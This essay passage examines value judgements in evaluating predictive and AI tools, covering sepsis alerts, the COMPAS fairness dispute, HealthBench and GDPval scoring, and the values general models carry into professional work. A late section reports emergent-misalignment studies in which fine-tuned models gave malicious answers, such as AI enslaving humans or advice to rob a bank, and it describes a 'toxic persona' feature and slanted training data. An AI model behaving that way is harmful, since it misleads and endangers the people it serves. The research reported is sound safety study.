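Tool A finds 20 more ill patients than Tool B but raises 140 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. Similar calculations give the other boundaries in the table.

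| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Best option |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Flag nobody |
| 1 to 7 | Tool B |
| 7 to 35 | Tool A |
| More than 35 | Flag everybody |

Two doctors who disagree about whether a miss is ten or thirty times as bad as a false alarm should both choose tool A from the available options, so they don't need to settle the disagreement. Vickers and Elkin recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, which shows a team whether its disagreement affects the choice of tool. If one doctor says five times and the other says ten, the disagreement does affect the choice, and they can't use the plot to decide which ratio is right.

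### Who sets the threshold in practice?

For Jeffrey's division of labour to work, the user of a tool must receive a reasonably accurate probability and be free to apply her own view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how far a real tool can be from this. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the alert level set at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis.

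The model flagged 843 cases of sepsis and raised 6,128 false alarms, or about seven for each case. By the reasoning behind net benefit, these alerts are better than none only if missing a case is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If it is more than about 17 times as bad, checking everybody is better than using the model. This calculation overstates the alerts' value, because doctors had already noticed many of the patients the model flagged. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time. If the alerts could help only those patients, a miss would have to be about 37 times as bad as a false alarm to justify them.

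A doctor at the bedside doesn't make this comparison, since she sees only whether the system has issued an alert. The company recommends a range of alert levels, and the hospital chooses one from that range long before the patient arrives. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the Michigan figures describe an older product. Training on local patients may improve the scores, but someone still has to choose the alert level.

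Other tools give the user a score but sort it into bands. Johnson discusses the guide that comes with COMPAS, the reoffending score. It divides the handling of a case into five steps: assessing the person, interpreting the results, planning, carrying out the plan and evaluating it. The score belongs to the first step, and people are responsible for the rest. One official might use the score to decide on bail and another to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. Their mistakes have different consequences, as the doctor's and the vet's do. The guide leaves these decisions to the officials, so it seems to follow Jeffrey's advice.

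But the score is a number from 1 to 10, which the tool also labels low, medium or high risk. The number ranks the defendant against other people and is not a probability, so a judge can't use it in the threshold rule. The line between medium and high is also a threshold, and the tool's makers drew it without knowing which decision the judge would face. Johnson cites research in which such scores influenced judges' rulings.

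In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they have to communicate their results. When risk is reported in bands, a developer who has to call a 20% chance of reoffending either "medium" or "high" needs to think about what a judge is likely to do in response to each word. Reporting the percentage instead would leave much of this judgement to the judge.

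The percentage would also have to be roughly right. Suppose the hospital's managers think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so they tell the nurses to phone everyone who scores at least 0.1. If only 3% of patients who score 0.1 come back, the nurses will in effect be treating a miss as about 32 times as bad. Before the tool goes into use, somebody has to decide how closely its probabilities must match how often patients actually come back, and the answer depends on how much harm a mismatch would do. Rudner's reply to Jeffrey applies to this decision.

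At many hospitals, the number of staff determines the threshold. If the sixtieth and last patient on this month's follow-up list has a score of 0.31, the hospital is acting as if a miss were about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. In January, when more patients are very ill, the sixtieth might have a score of 0.45, and the ratio falls to 1.2 even though the managers haven't changed their minds about emergencies. They may believe that a miss is four times as bad and want to phone everyone above 0.2, but there aren't enough nurses. When calls are limited, the main harm of a false alarm is that somebody else doesn't get a call.

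Whoever set the budget for nurses therefore largely decided which mistakes were worse, perhaps without having heard of the tool, and the engineer can truthfully say that she never decided it. If the hospital hires more nurses, they can phone patients further down the list without any change to the software.

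## What does a good evaluation score leave undecided?

The follow-up tool was right about 880 of the 1,000 past patients in its test, so the engineer could truthfully report 88% accuracy, but a program that flagged nobody would have been just as accurate.

The managers could instead compare the tool with chance. Its 60 names included 30 readmissions, while 60 names picked at random would include only about seven. This comparison is just as true and makes the tool look much better. Either figure depends on several choices. The team chose whose records to use as test cases and decided on the reference answers, including how to label the patient who died at home. It also chose what to compare the tool with and which metric to use, such as accuracy, which determined how much weight each of the two kinds of mistake received. Somebody still has to set a pass mark, because the figures don't show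 whether catching a quarter of the readmissions is enough.

Professional knowledge can settle some of what a score leaves undecided. If the nurses' own picks would have included 35 readmissions, the tool is worse at finding them than the practice it would replace, and showing this takes no moral argument. Fairness is harder to settle because people can agree on every figure in a test and still disagree about which ones matter.

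### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, journalists at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica tested COMPAS, the reoffending score, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated a medium or high score (5 or more out of 10) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives the main results, with new-arrest rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

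| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those who scored medium or high (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the last row, which shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica preferred calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend equally often whatever their race. COMPAS roughly meets that standard too.

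ProPublica answered that the product's customers are mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly marks as future criminals. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, so she cares about the last row. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the second row, because it gives his chance of getting a bad score anyway.

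### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by building a slightly better tool. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the measures are mathematically linked.

Take a group in which a proportion p reoffend. The tool flags all of these people except the ones it misses, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

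FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, along with 200 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17%. The tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

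The developers could equalise the false positive rates, but the groups would then differ in PPV or FNR. If they lowered the first group's rate to 17% and kept its PPV at 0.6, the tool would miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If they raised the second group's rate to 40% and kept its FNR at 0.4, only 39% of the flags in that group would be right. The conflict disappears only when the base rates are equal or in extreme cases, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

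The identity also explains most of ProPublica's gap. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the PPV and FNR that COMPAS had for Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, much closer to their actual 23% than to the 45% for Black defendants.

### What the arithmetic can't decide

A court can learn from the identity that it can't meet every fairness criterion at once, but not which one to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and her analysis shows that a score's effects depend heavily on how the court uses it.

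Alexandra Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives the minimum penalty to defendants with a low risk score and the maximum to everyone else. Among people who won't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups then equals the difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. With penalties of 12 and 36 months and ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who won't reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who won't. Under this policy, a defendant has most reason to object to the false positive rate.

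Some American courts use risk scores to decide who gets help with staying out of trouble. Chouldechova gives the example of the PCRA, a federal score. A false positive then means that someone gets help they don't need, and a false negative means that someone who needs help doesn't get it. If COMPAS were used this way with the same error rates, white defendants would have the stronger complaint, because nearly half of those who go on to reoffend would go without help.

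The base rates may also be misleading, since they count arrests, not offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that fairness constraints can correct for biased arrest records and so needn't make predictions of violent crime less accurate. If offending were equally common in both groups, a tool could in principle have equal error rates and equal predictive values, measured against offending. Whether it is equally common is a question of fact, but we can't answer it from arrest records. Even if we knew the rates of offending, we would still have to choose between the measures if those rates differed.

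### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of these measures don't measure fairness. In a simplified version of his example, 200 people each hold a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it. In room A, 50 people have coins with a 90% chance of heads and 50 have coins with a 10% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. A program reads each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

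If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, half the coins in each room will land heads. In room A, the program wrongly predicts heads for 5 of the 50 people whose coins land tails, a false positive rate of 10%. In room B, it does so for 20 of the 50, or 40%. The false negative rates are also 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%.

Yet the program judges each person only by that person's own coin, with perfect information. It is hard to see how it wrongs anyone in room B, whose coins are less predictable. Hedden concluded that fairness doesn't require equal error rates or equal predictive values. Of the usual fairness measures, the program satisfies only calibration, since a coin marked 60% lands heads 60% of the time in either room. Some legal scholars take a similar view of error rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote Megan Stevenson, who wrote that most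 other researchers don't use unequal false positive rates to measure racial bias either.

One reply, made by the law professor Deborah Hellman in 2020, is that unequal error rates can be a symptom of unfairness even if they aren't unfair in themselves. She also argued that equal predictive value concerns what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat them.

Comparing false negative rates between groups can reveal a problem that a calibration check doesn't. The hospital's tool can't observe a patient's true risk, so it has to estimate it from the records. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test patients speak little English and have sparse records, so the tool gives each of them a score of 0.12. Twelve of them come back, so these scores are perfectly calibrated. But all 100 patients score far below the top sixty, so the tool misses all twelve who come back, compared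 with 72% of those who come back among the other patients. That difference would prompt somebody to look at the records.

Hedden could accept this, because his claim was about what fairness requires of a prediction. He could still say that the hospital acted unfairly by keeping such poor records. On either view, the managers would do well to find out what is causing a gap before trying to close it. Better records might help these 100 patients, but lowering the threshold for them would not, because the tool can't tell them apart.

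### Turning a doctor's opinion into points

The testers of COMPAS could at least look up whether someone had been arrested again. When a professional asks an AI assistant for advice, often no later event shows whether the answer was good, so the test's designers have to decide what counts as a good answer.

OpenAI's HealthBench scores replies to health conversations against written criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 48,562 criteria and 5,000 realistic conversations, which OpenAI selected for difficulty. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes the scoring. The assistant replies to the last message in a conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, then checks the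 reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation, such as mentioning a necessary fact or avoiding jargon. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so a reply can lose points for doing something harmful. The score is the total for the criteria that the reply meets, compared with the maximum possible.

Suppose someone asks what to take for a heavy cold. The physicians agree on four criteria for scoring the answer, but two of the physicians would assign different points to those criteria.

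| Criterion | Assistant A | Assistant B | First doctor's points | Second doctor's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the main remedies | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Gives doses for each | Yes | No | 8 | 3 |
| Asks about blood pressure before suggesting a decongestant | No | Yes | 3 | 8 |
| Explains which symptoms need a doctor | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |

With the first doctor's points, A scores 17 out of 20 (85%) and B scores 12 (60%). With the second doctor's points, the scores are reversed. The doctors agree on what each reply contains and what a good reply would contain, but they differ on how much a complete answer matters compared with a cautious one.

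Evidence could narrow the doctors' disagreement. Decongestants can raise blood pressure, and the doctors could find out how often that harms people and how often people who aren't told a dose take too much. They would still have to weigh a rare serious harm against a common inconvenience. The right points may also depend on who is asking, since a pharmacist with the patient's file open has less need to be asked about blood pressure.

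One conversation about a cold hardly matters among 5,000, but a consistent preference for completeness would. Suppose that across the benchmark A earns 80% of the points available for completeness and 50% of those for caution, while B earns 60% and 75%. A will score higher overall only if completeness carries more than five-ninths of the points. If the developer published the two scores separately, each hospital could apply its own weights.

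Averaging also hides a judgement about how much the worst answers should count. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that average scores on HealthBench had doubled within a year but that worst-case performance was a third lower. If one assistant scores 60 every time and another scores 80 four times out of five and 10 the fifth time, the second has the higher average, 66. But a hospital might reasonably prefer the first for questions about chest pain.

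### How often do the doctors agree?

The overall disagreement rate among HealthBench's physicians was 22.5%, but it varied with the type of criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found the rate highest for criteria about seeking more context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest for criteria about hedging (19.2%).

Not all of this disagreement should be attributed to differences in values. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, and a majority vote classed about 70% as normative. The models' individual figures ranged from 71% to 91%. Doctors disagreed slightly more about criteria with more normative wording, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the reply together explained only about 1% of the variation. Some of the rest may be inconsistency. In one study they cite, pathologists who looked again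 at a borderline breast biopsy agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

These figures also cover only whether the doctors thought a reply met a criterion. They don't show whether the doctors would have given that criterion the same number of points. Disagreement like that in the cold example would come on top of the 22.5%.

Disagreement among graders limits what a score can show. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, so its errors can't be judged against a single correct set of verdicts. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of the random error from a model's score, but not the effect of a leaning that most of the graders share.

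### Better than a doctor at what?

In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, along with ChatGPT for Clinicians, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes as a free version of the chatbot for medical professionals. The test uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work, covering consultation on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each example.

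Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives the results. GPT-5.4, running in the clinicians' version, scored 59.0. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. The basic GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. (Newer models have since replaced these.)

The comparison with physicians is evidence that the product writes good replies to such questions. It is weaker evidence about who is the better clinician, because doctors spend much of their time examining patients, and writing chat messages isn't usually their job. The choice of cases also affects the result. About a third came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI chose cases that were difficult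 for its own models, which should, if anything, have put them at a disadvantage, but it also designed the test and the product.

A score can also include a preference about how long an answer should be. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides, reports a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. A penalty makes sense for busy clinicians, and without one a model could gain points by mentioning everything. But 1.47 points is more than the 1.1-point gap between the basic GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so a clinician who doesn't mind reading another paragraph might rank those two models in the opposite order.

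### Asking experts which piece of work is better

Experts can also judge whole pieces of work by comparing them, without written points. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took this approach. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

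In GDPval, graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as the human expert's or better 47.6% of the time. Claude was particularly good at appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy. The graders could weigh appearance against accuracy as they saw fit, so the ranking of the two models partly reflects the weights they chose. The graders had to justify their choices but, unlike HealthBench's doctors, did not write down their weights.

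Two experts comparing the same pair agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and later work relies more heavily on such graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, used a language model to judge GDPval tasks. The model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

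A win rate also treats all losses alike. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They most often judged it acceptable but not as good. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. *Joules-to-GDP* credits a win or tie with the task's full dollar value and a loss with nothing, so a usable but slightly inferior set of accounts counts the same as advice to commit fraud, though an accountancy firm would presumably want to treat them differently.

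The firm would also need its own pass mark, which depends on how it plans to use the tool. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But checking a piece of work took an expert 109 minutes, and GPT-5's work beat the human's only 39% of the time. If an expert checked every piece and redid the other 61% from scratch, the work would go only 1.12 times faster than without the model. A firm that accepted merely adequate work would save far more time, but the firm and its clients would have to decide whether the clients should get work of that standard.

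Real tasks also tend to be vaguer than GDPval's, whose prompts explain precisely what the client wants. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut those prompts to 42% of their length. At CarCorp, deciding what counted as a "good lead" affected borrowers more than any other step. A test that states the problem in full can't show how an assistant would make that decision.

### Values in the choice of test

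*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that value judgements in benchmarks are unavoidable, and compares benchmarks with IQ tests. "Intelligence", like "health", is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone intelligent reports what she can do and also praises her. Researchers who want to measure intelligence therefore have to decide which abilities deserve to be called intelligence.

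Some psychologists have tried to avoid this by measuring only *g*, a statistical factor common to performance on many mental tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* does not determine how to define narrower abilities, and that it may vary with the set of tasks in the test. Checking whether scores predict success in later life does not avoid the problem either, because the researcher has to decide which kinds of success are important enough to predict.

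To choose tasks for its GDPval evaluation, OpenAI started with sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it selected the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. That is a sensible way to study AI's effect on the economy, but it leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a sick relative. Someone who wanted to know whether AI makes people's lives better would have picked different tasks.

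The field's habits also influence these choices. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, annotated 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. They found that 96% appealed to performance and 84% to efficiency, while none mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. A paper about a faster training method may have little reason to mention justice, so leaving it out doesn't prove indifference. But a hospital that adopts the field's usual measures shouldn't assume that someone has already considered its patients' autonomy.

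A defender of benchmarks can accept all this and still prefer a value-laden test to no test. Without a shared test, a company can call its assistant "clinically excellent" and nobody can show otherwise. Once the criteria and points are public, people with opposed values can calculate the same score, and it doesn't depend on what the company wants it to be. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li don't dispute this. They want benchmark makers to document their values, and they still consider a limited form of neutrality important.

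The COMPAS dispute supports the defender, because ProPublica published its data and others could check it, which led to a correction that both sides have to accept, whatever they think fairness requires. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the sample had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. By Chouldechova's identity, however, it lowers the overall positive predictive value, which is the share of defendants with a medium or high score who reoffended, from 61% to about 52%.

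Checking a score's calculation doesn't settle whether it was the right score to calculate, but people can use open data to calculate a different one. OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for GDPval's 220 graded tasks. An accountancy firm that cares more about avoiding disasters than about slide layout could run an assistant on the accountancy tasks and have its own partners grade the results.

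## Do professional tools built on general models inherit their values?

Companies build many newer professional tools by adapting a general language model to one task, such as drafting discharge letters, searching case law or answering questions about pensions. The model has already learned from text on almost every subject, and its maker has trained it to behave in certain ways. In its constitution for the Claude models, for example, Anthropic asks them to weigh people's autonomy, protection from harm, individual wellbeing and equal treatment. A hospital that builds a tool on Claude therefore starts with a model whose maker has already tried to give it values.

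### Four ways to restrict a general model

Suppose the hospital wants an assistant that drafts discharge letters and suggests next steps. The easiest way to restrict a general model is to have the software begin every conversation with written instructions, such as "use only the patient's record" and "decline other subjects". These change the model's behaviour only while they are present, so anyone who can edit them can remove the restriction.

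The hospital can also supply documents, such as clinical guidelines. Software searches them and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Other professions can use court judgments or company accounts in the same way. The model can follow a rule stated in a passage, but its general tendencies have more influence on the answer when two guidelines conflict or neither fits the patient.

In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the work they want. This changes the model's weights, so the effect remains even without instructions.

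A filter is a separate program that blocks questions or answers on the wrong subject, but it doesn't affect how the model handles the questions that get through. A staff policy or a contract does even less, because it limits only how people are permitted to use the model. If the hospital merely forbids nurses to use the assistant for anything but discharge letters, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

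A product can combine all of these and still leave value judgements to the model, because such judgements can arise within the permitted task. For example, one draft of a letter about an 84-year-old man who turned down dialysis might say that he refused treatment, while another might say that he chose to spend his remaining time at home. Both drafts are accurate and on topic, so no filter would block either, but his GP might treat him differently depending on which one they read.

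### What do models choose when values conflict?

In *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave four models a standard values questionnaire 20 times each, along with dilemmas from primary care. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match its recommendations, so later researchers have studied the choices models make.

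Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models in seven fields, including healthcare, law, business and defence. Only 113,400 of the main answers concerned values. In each of these, the model chose between two of ten basic values, such as security and pleasure. The other main answers were about which evidence or sources to trust, and the total also includes some repeats to check consistency.

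Four of the eight models chose universalism, or concern for all people and nature, most often, and the other four chose security. Their choices also varied by field. In defence, six models chose security most often. In healthcare, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose self-direction in 72.8% of the contests that included it, compared with 64.3% overall, and chose security less often than usual.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Each model had to invent a dilemma before choosing, so no two models faced the same cases. A model that favours security could have written stories in which security plainly mattered more. When Lee had the models write five stories for the same pair of values and the same circumstances, they made the same choice all five times in only 57% to 69% of cases. Random choices would all match in about 6% of cases, so the models do have leanings, but the details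 of the story often matter too. The results are also hard to check because Lee, who founded the organisation that runs the benchmark, has not released its scenarios.

### Fifty dilemmas for models and doctors

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, compared language models with doctors on 50 clinical dilemmas they had prepared, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. Two physicians reviewed each dilemma. Twelve models answered every dilemma ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered every dilemma once.

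In one case, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. Holding him protects him from harm (nonmaleficence) and serves his interests (beneficence), but it violates his autonomy and counts against justice. For each option, the researchers recorded +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated the value and 0 if it did neither. Subtracting the second option's figure from the first's gives a difference, Δ, for each value. They then looked for the four weights, w, that best explained a model's or a doctor's choices:

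ln(p/(1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Suppose not holding the patient is neutral on all four values, so the differences are −1, +1, +1 and −1. An adviser with weights of 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, in the same order, would recommend holding him about 45% of the time. If the weight on autonomy fell to 0.5, the figure would rise to 69%.

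The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The other eight models were within the range of individual physicians.

Any one of those eight would still have leanings of its own, and a hospital that chose it would bring those leanings to every patient's care. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation, yet in 82% of cases a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another doctor, but this helps less if both doctors consult the same assistant.

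The weights are rough. When other physicians rescored the options, the value with the largest share changed for half of the models. The models' ranking by distance from the physician panel changed much less, so we can be more confident that GPT-5.2 chose differently from the panel than about which values explain the difference.

### From a forced choice to a real conversation

A forced-choice test shows how a model tends to resolve a conflict when it has to pick one option. In ordinary use, the hospital's assistant could often avoid choosing by asking what the patient wants, setting out both options or suggesting that a consultant decide.

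Chandak and colleagues tested part of this by removing the instruction to choose. About 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options, so the instruction doesn't explain the models' decisiveness. But the prompt still listed only those options, and the researchers had written the cases to make deferring difficult. Their results don't show how often such conflicts arise on a ward, or how often a doctor would follow the advice. The models usually mentioned values on both sides before choosing, so a doctor who read the whole answer would often see reasons for the other option.

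In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether models change their medical advice when patients say what matters to them. The study was a small pilot with one cancer case and one heart case. When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 (conservative) to 5 (aggressive), while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Basu then added patient statements, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Every reply acknowledged the patient's wishes, but the recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model.

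The models rated how aggressive their own advice was, and nobody checked the ratings against a doctor's. We also don't know how large the shift should have been. If the advice is already conservative, it may need little change for a patient who wants gentle treatment. The differences between the models before any patient stated a preference are more informative, because the hospital would inherit them just by choosing a supplier.

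### Bad training in one subject can spread to others

Fine-tuning a general model for a narrow task changes the model itself, and the effects can spread well beyond the subject of the training. It may therefore not be the best way to make the model narrow.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. They asked the trained model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, which here means harmful or malicious. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

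Training a model on bad professional advice can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%.

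In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

The control experiments show that narrow training isn't enough to cause this. Models trained on secure code or correct advice didn't become broadly misaligned. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent the examples imply, since giving users insecure code suggests malice if they didn't ask for it.

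Wang and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including nasty ones. Strengthening a nasty character is one way to make bad advice more likely, but it also leads to bad behaviour on other subjects. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better.

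According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), narrow training instead wears away the safety training that a model received earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues saw the effect in a model that had never had such training. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues consider the cause still unknown because supporters of each explanation have used different models and data. In their own tests of eight models and 13 training sets, models that misbehaved about equally often could do so in very different ways. An overall rate therefore wouldn't show a hospital whether its model had begun to invent facts or to flatter patients.

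No hospital would deliberately train its assistant on bad advice, and most of the data in these experiments came from other language models, not real records. A hospital's old letters might include some mistakes, but Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment only when about a quarter of the health answers were wrong. Fewer than 200 good examples removed nearly all the misalignment from the model they had trained on insecure code. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data may also help. When these made up half of the data, only one of the six models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) showed a significant effect, at 18%.

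### Ordinary data with a slant

Accurate training data can also change a model's views on other subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, following a procedure OpenAI recommends to developers. One set answered economics questions in dry academic prose with a preference for free markets, and another answered the same questions from the left. The answers were defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

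The models' answers moved right or left on criminal justice and the environment, and even on holidays and food. Their arithmetic hardly changed, so a routine test of ability would not have revealed the shift. When asked eight open questions about its opinion of various groups of people, the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. A model trained on 100 chats about music, with answers in the voice of a conservative country fan, gave extreme answers 51% of the time.

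The researchers also imitated data that a company might use. Training on practical business questions shifted the model's politics in a similar direction, but less. Another dataset promoted food supplements without making false claims, and the model trained on it challenged dangerous delusions less often, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.59. This is a workshop paper about a few small datasets, so other companies' data might have weaker effects. But these changes are a more likely problem for a professional tool than a model that wants to enslave humanity.

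Removing the slant is difficult. A third set of economics training data was meant to be balanced, but the model trained on it was still politically to the right of the original. The balanced answers may have leaned right, or the original model may have leaned left. Deciding which model is neutral requires a political standard that the data can't supply.

### Can a profession's norms take over?

The evidence so far suggests that general models bring their own priorities to professional work. Adaptation can also make them behave more as the profession wants. The clinicians' version of GPT-5.4 did better than the basic model on HealthBench Professional, and the models Zhang and Coston tested wrote much better code once the prompt explained the setting. The correct advice in Wang's control experiments didn't make GPT-4o misaligned on other subjects.

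Instructions can also change a model's default value judgements. According to Basu, when Yu, Kohane and co-authors asked a model in a 2024 study to assess the same clinical case from different people's points of view, its judgements of risk and benefit changed accordingly. However, none of the six prompting methods that Basu tried on GPT-5.2 made it significantly more responsive to patients' wishes. That test used a single case, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

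Showing a model examples of good decisions may work less well than telling it the rule. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, gave nine models examples of a user's choices in which a value always went with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always prefer options that avoided harm and used formal language. The researchers then separated the two and asked what the user would choose next. The models followed the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Telling them to follow the value helped somewhat, but they still did worse than chance. A hospital that puts twenty of its best discharge letters in the prompt might therefore get the tone of those letters without the concern for patients behind them. (The experiment didn't test fine-tuning on such examples.)

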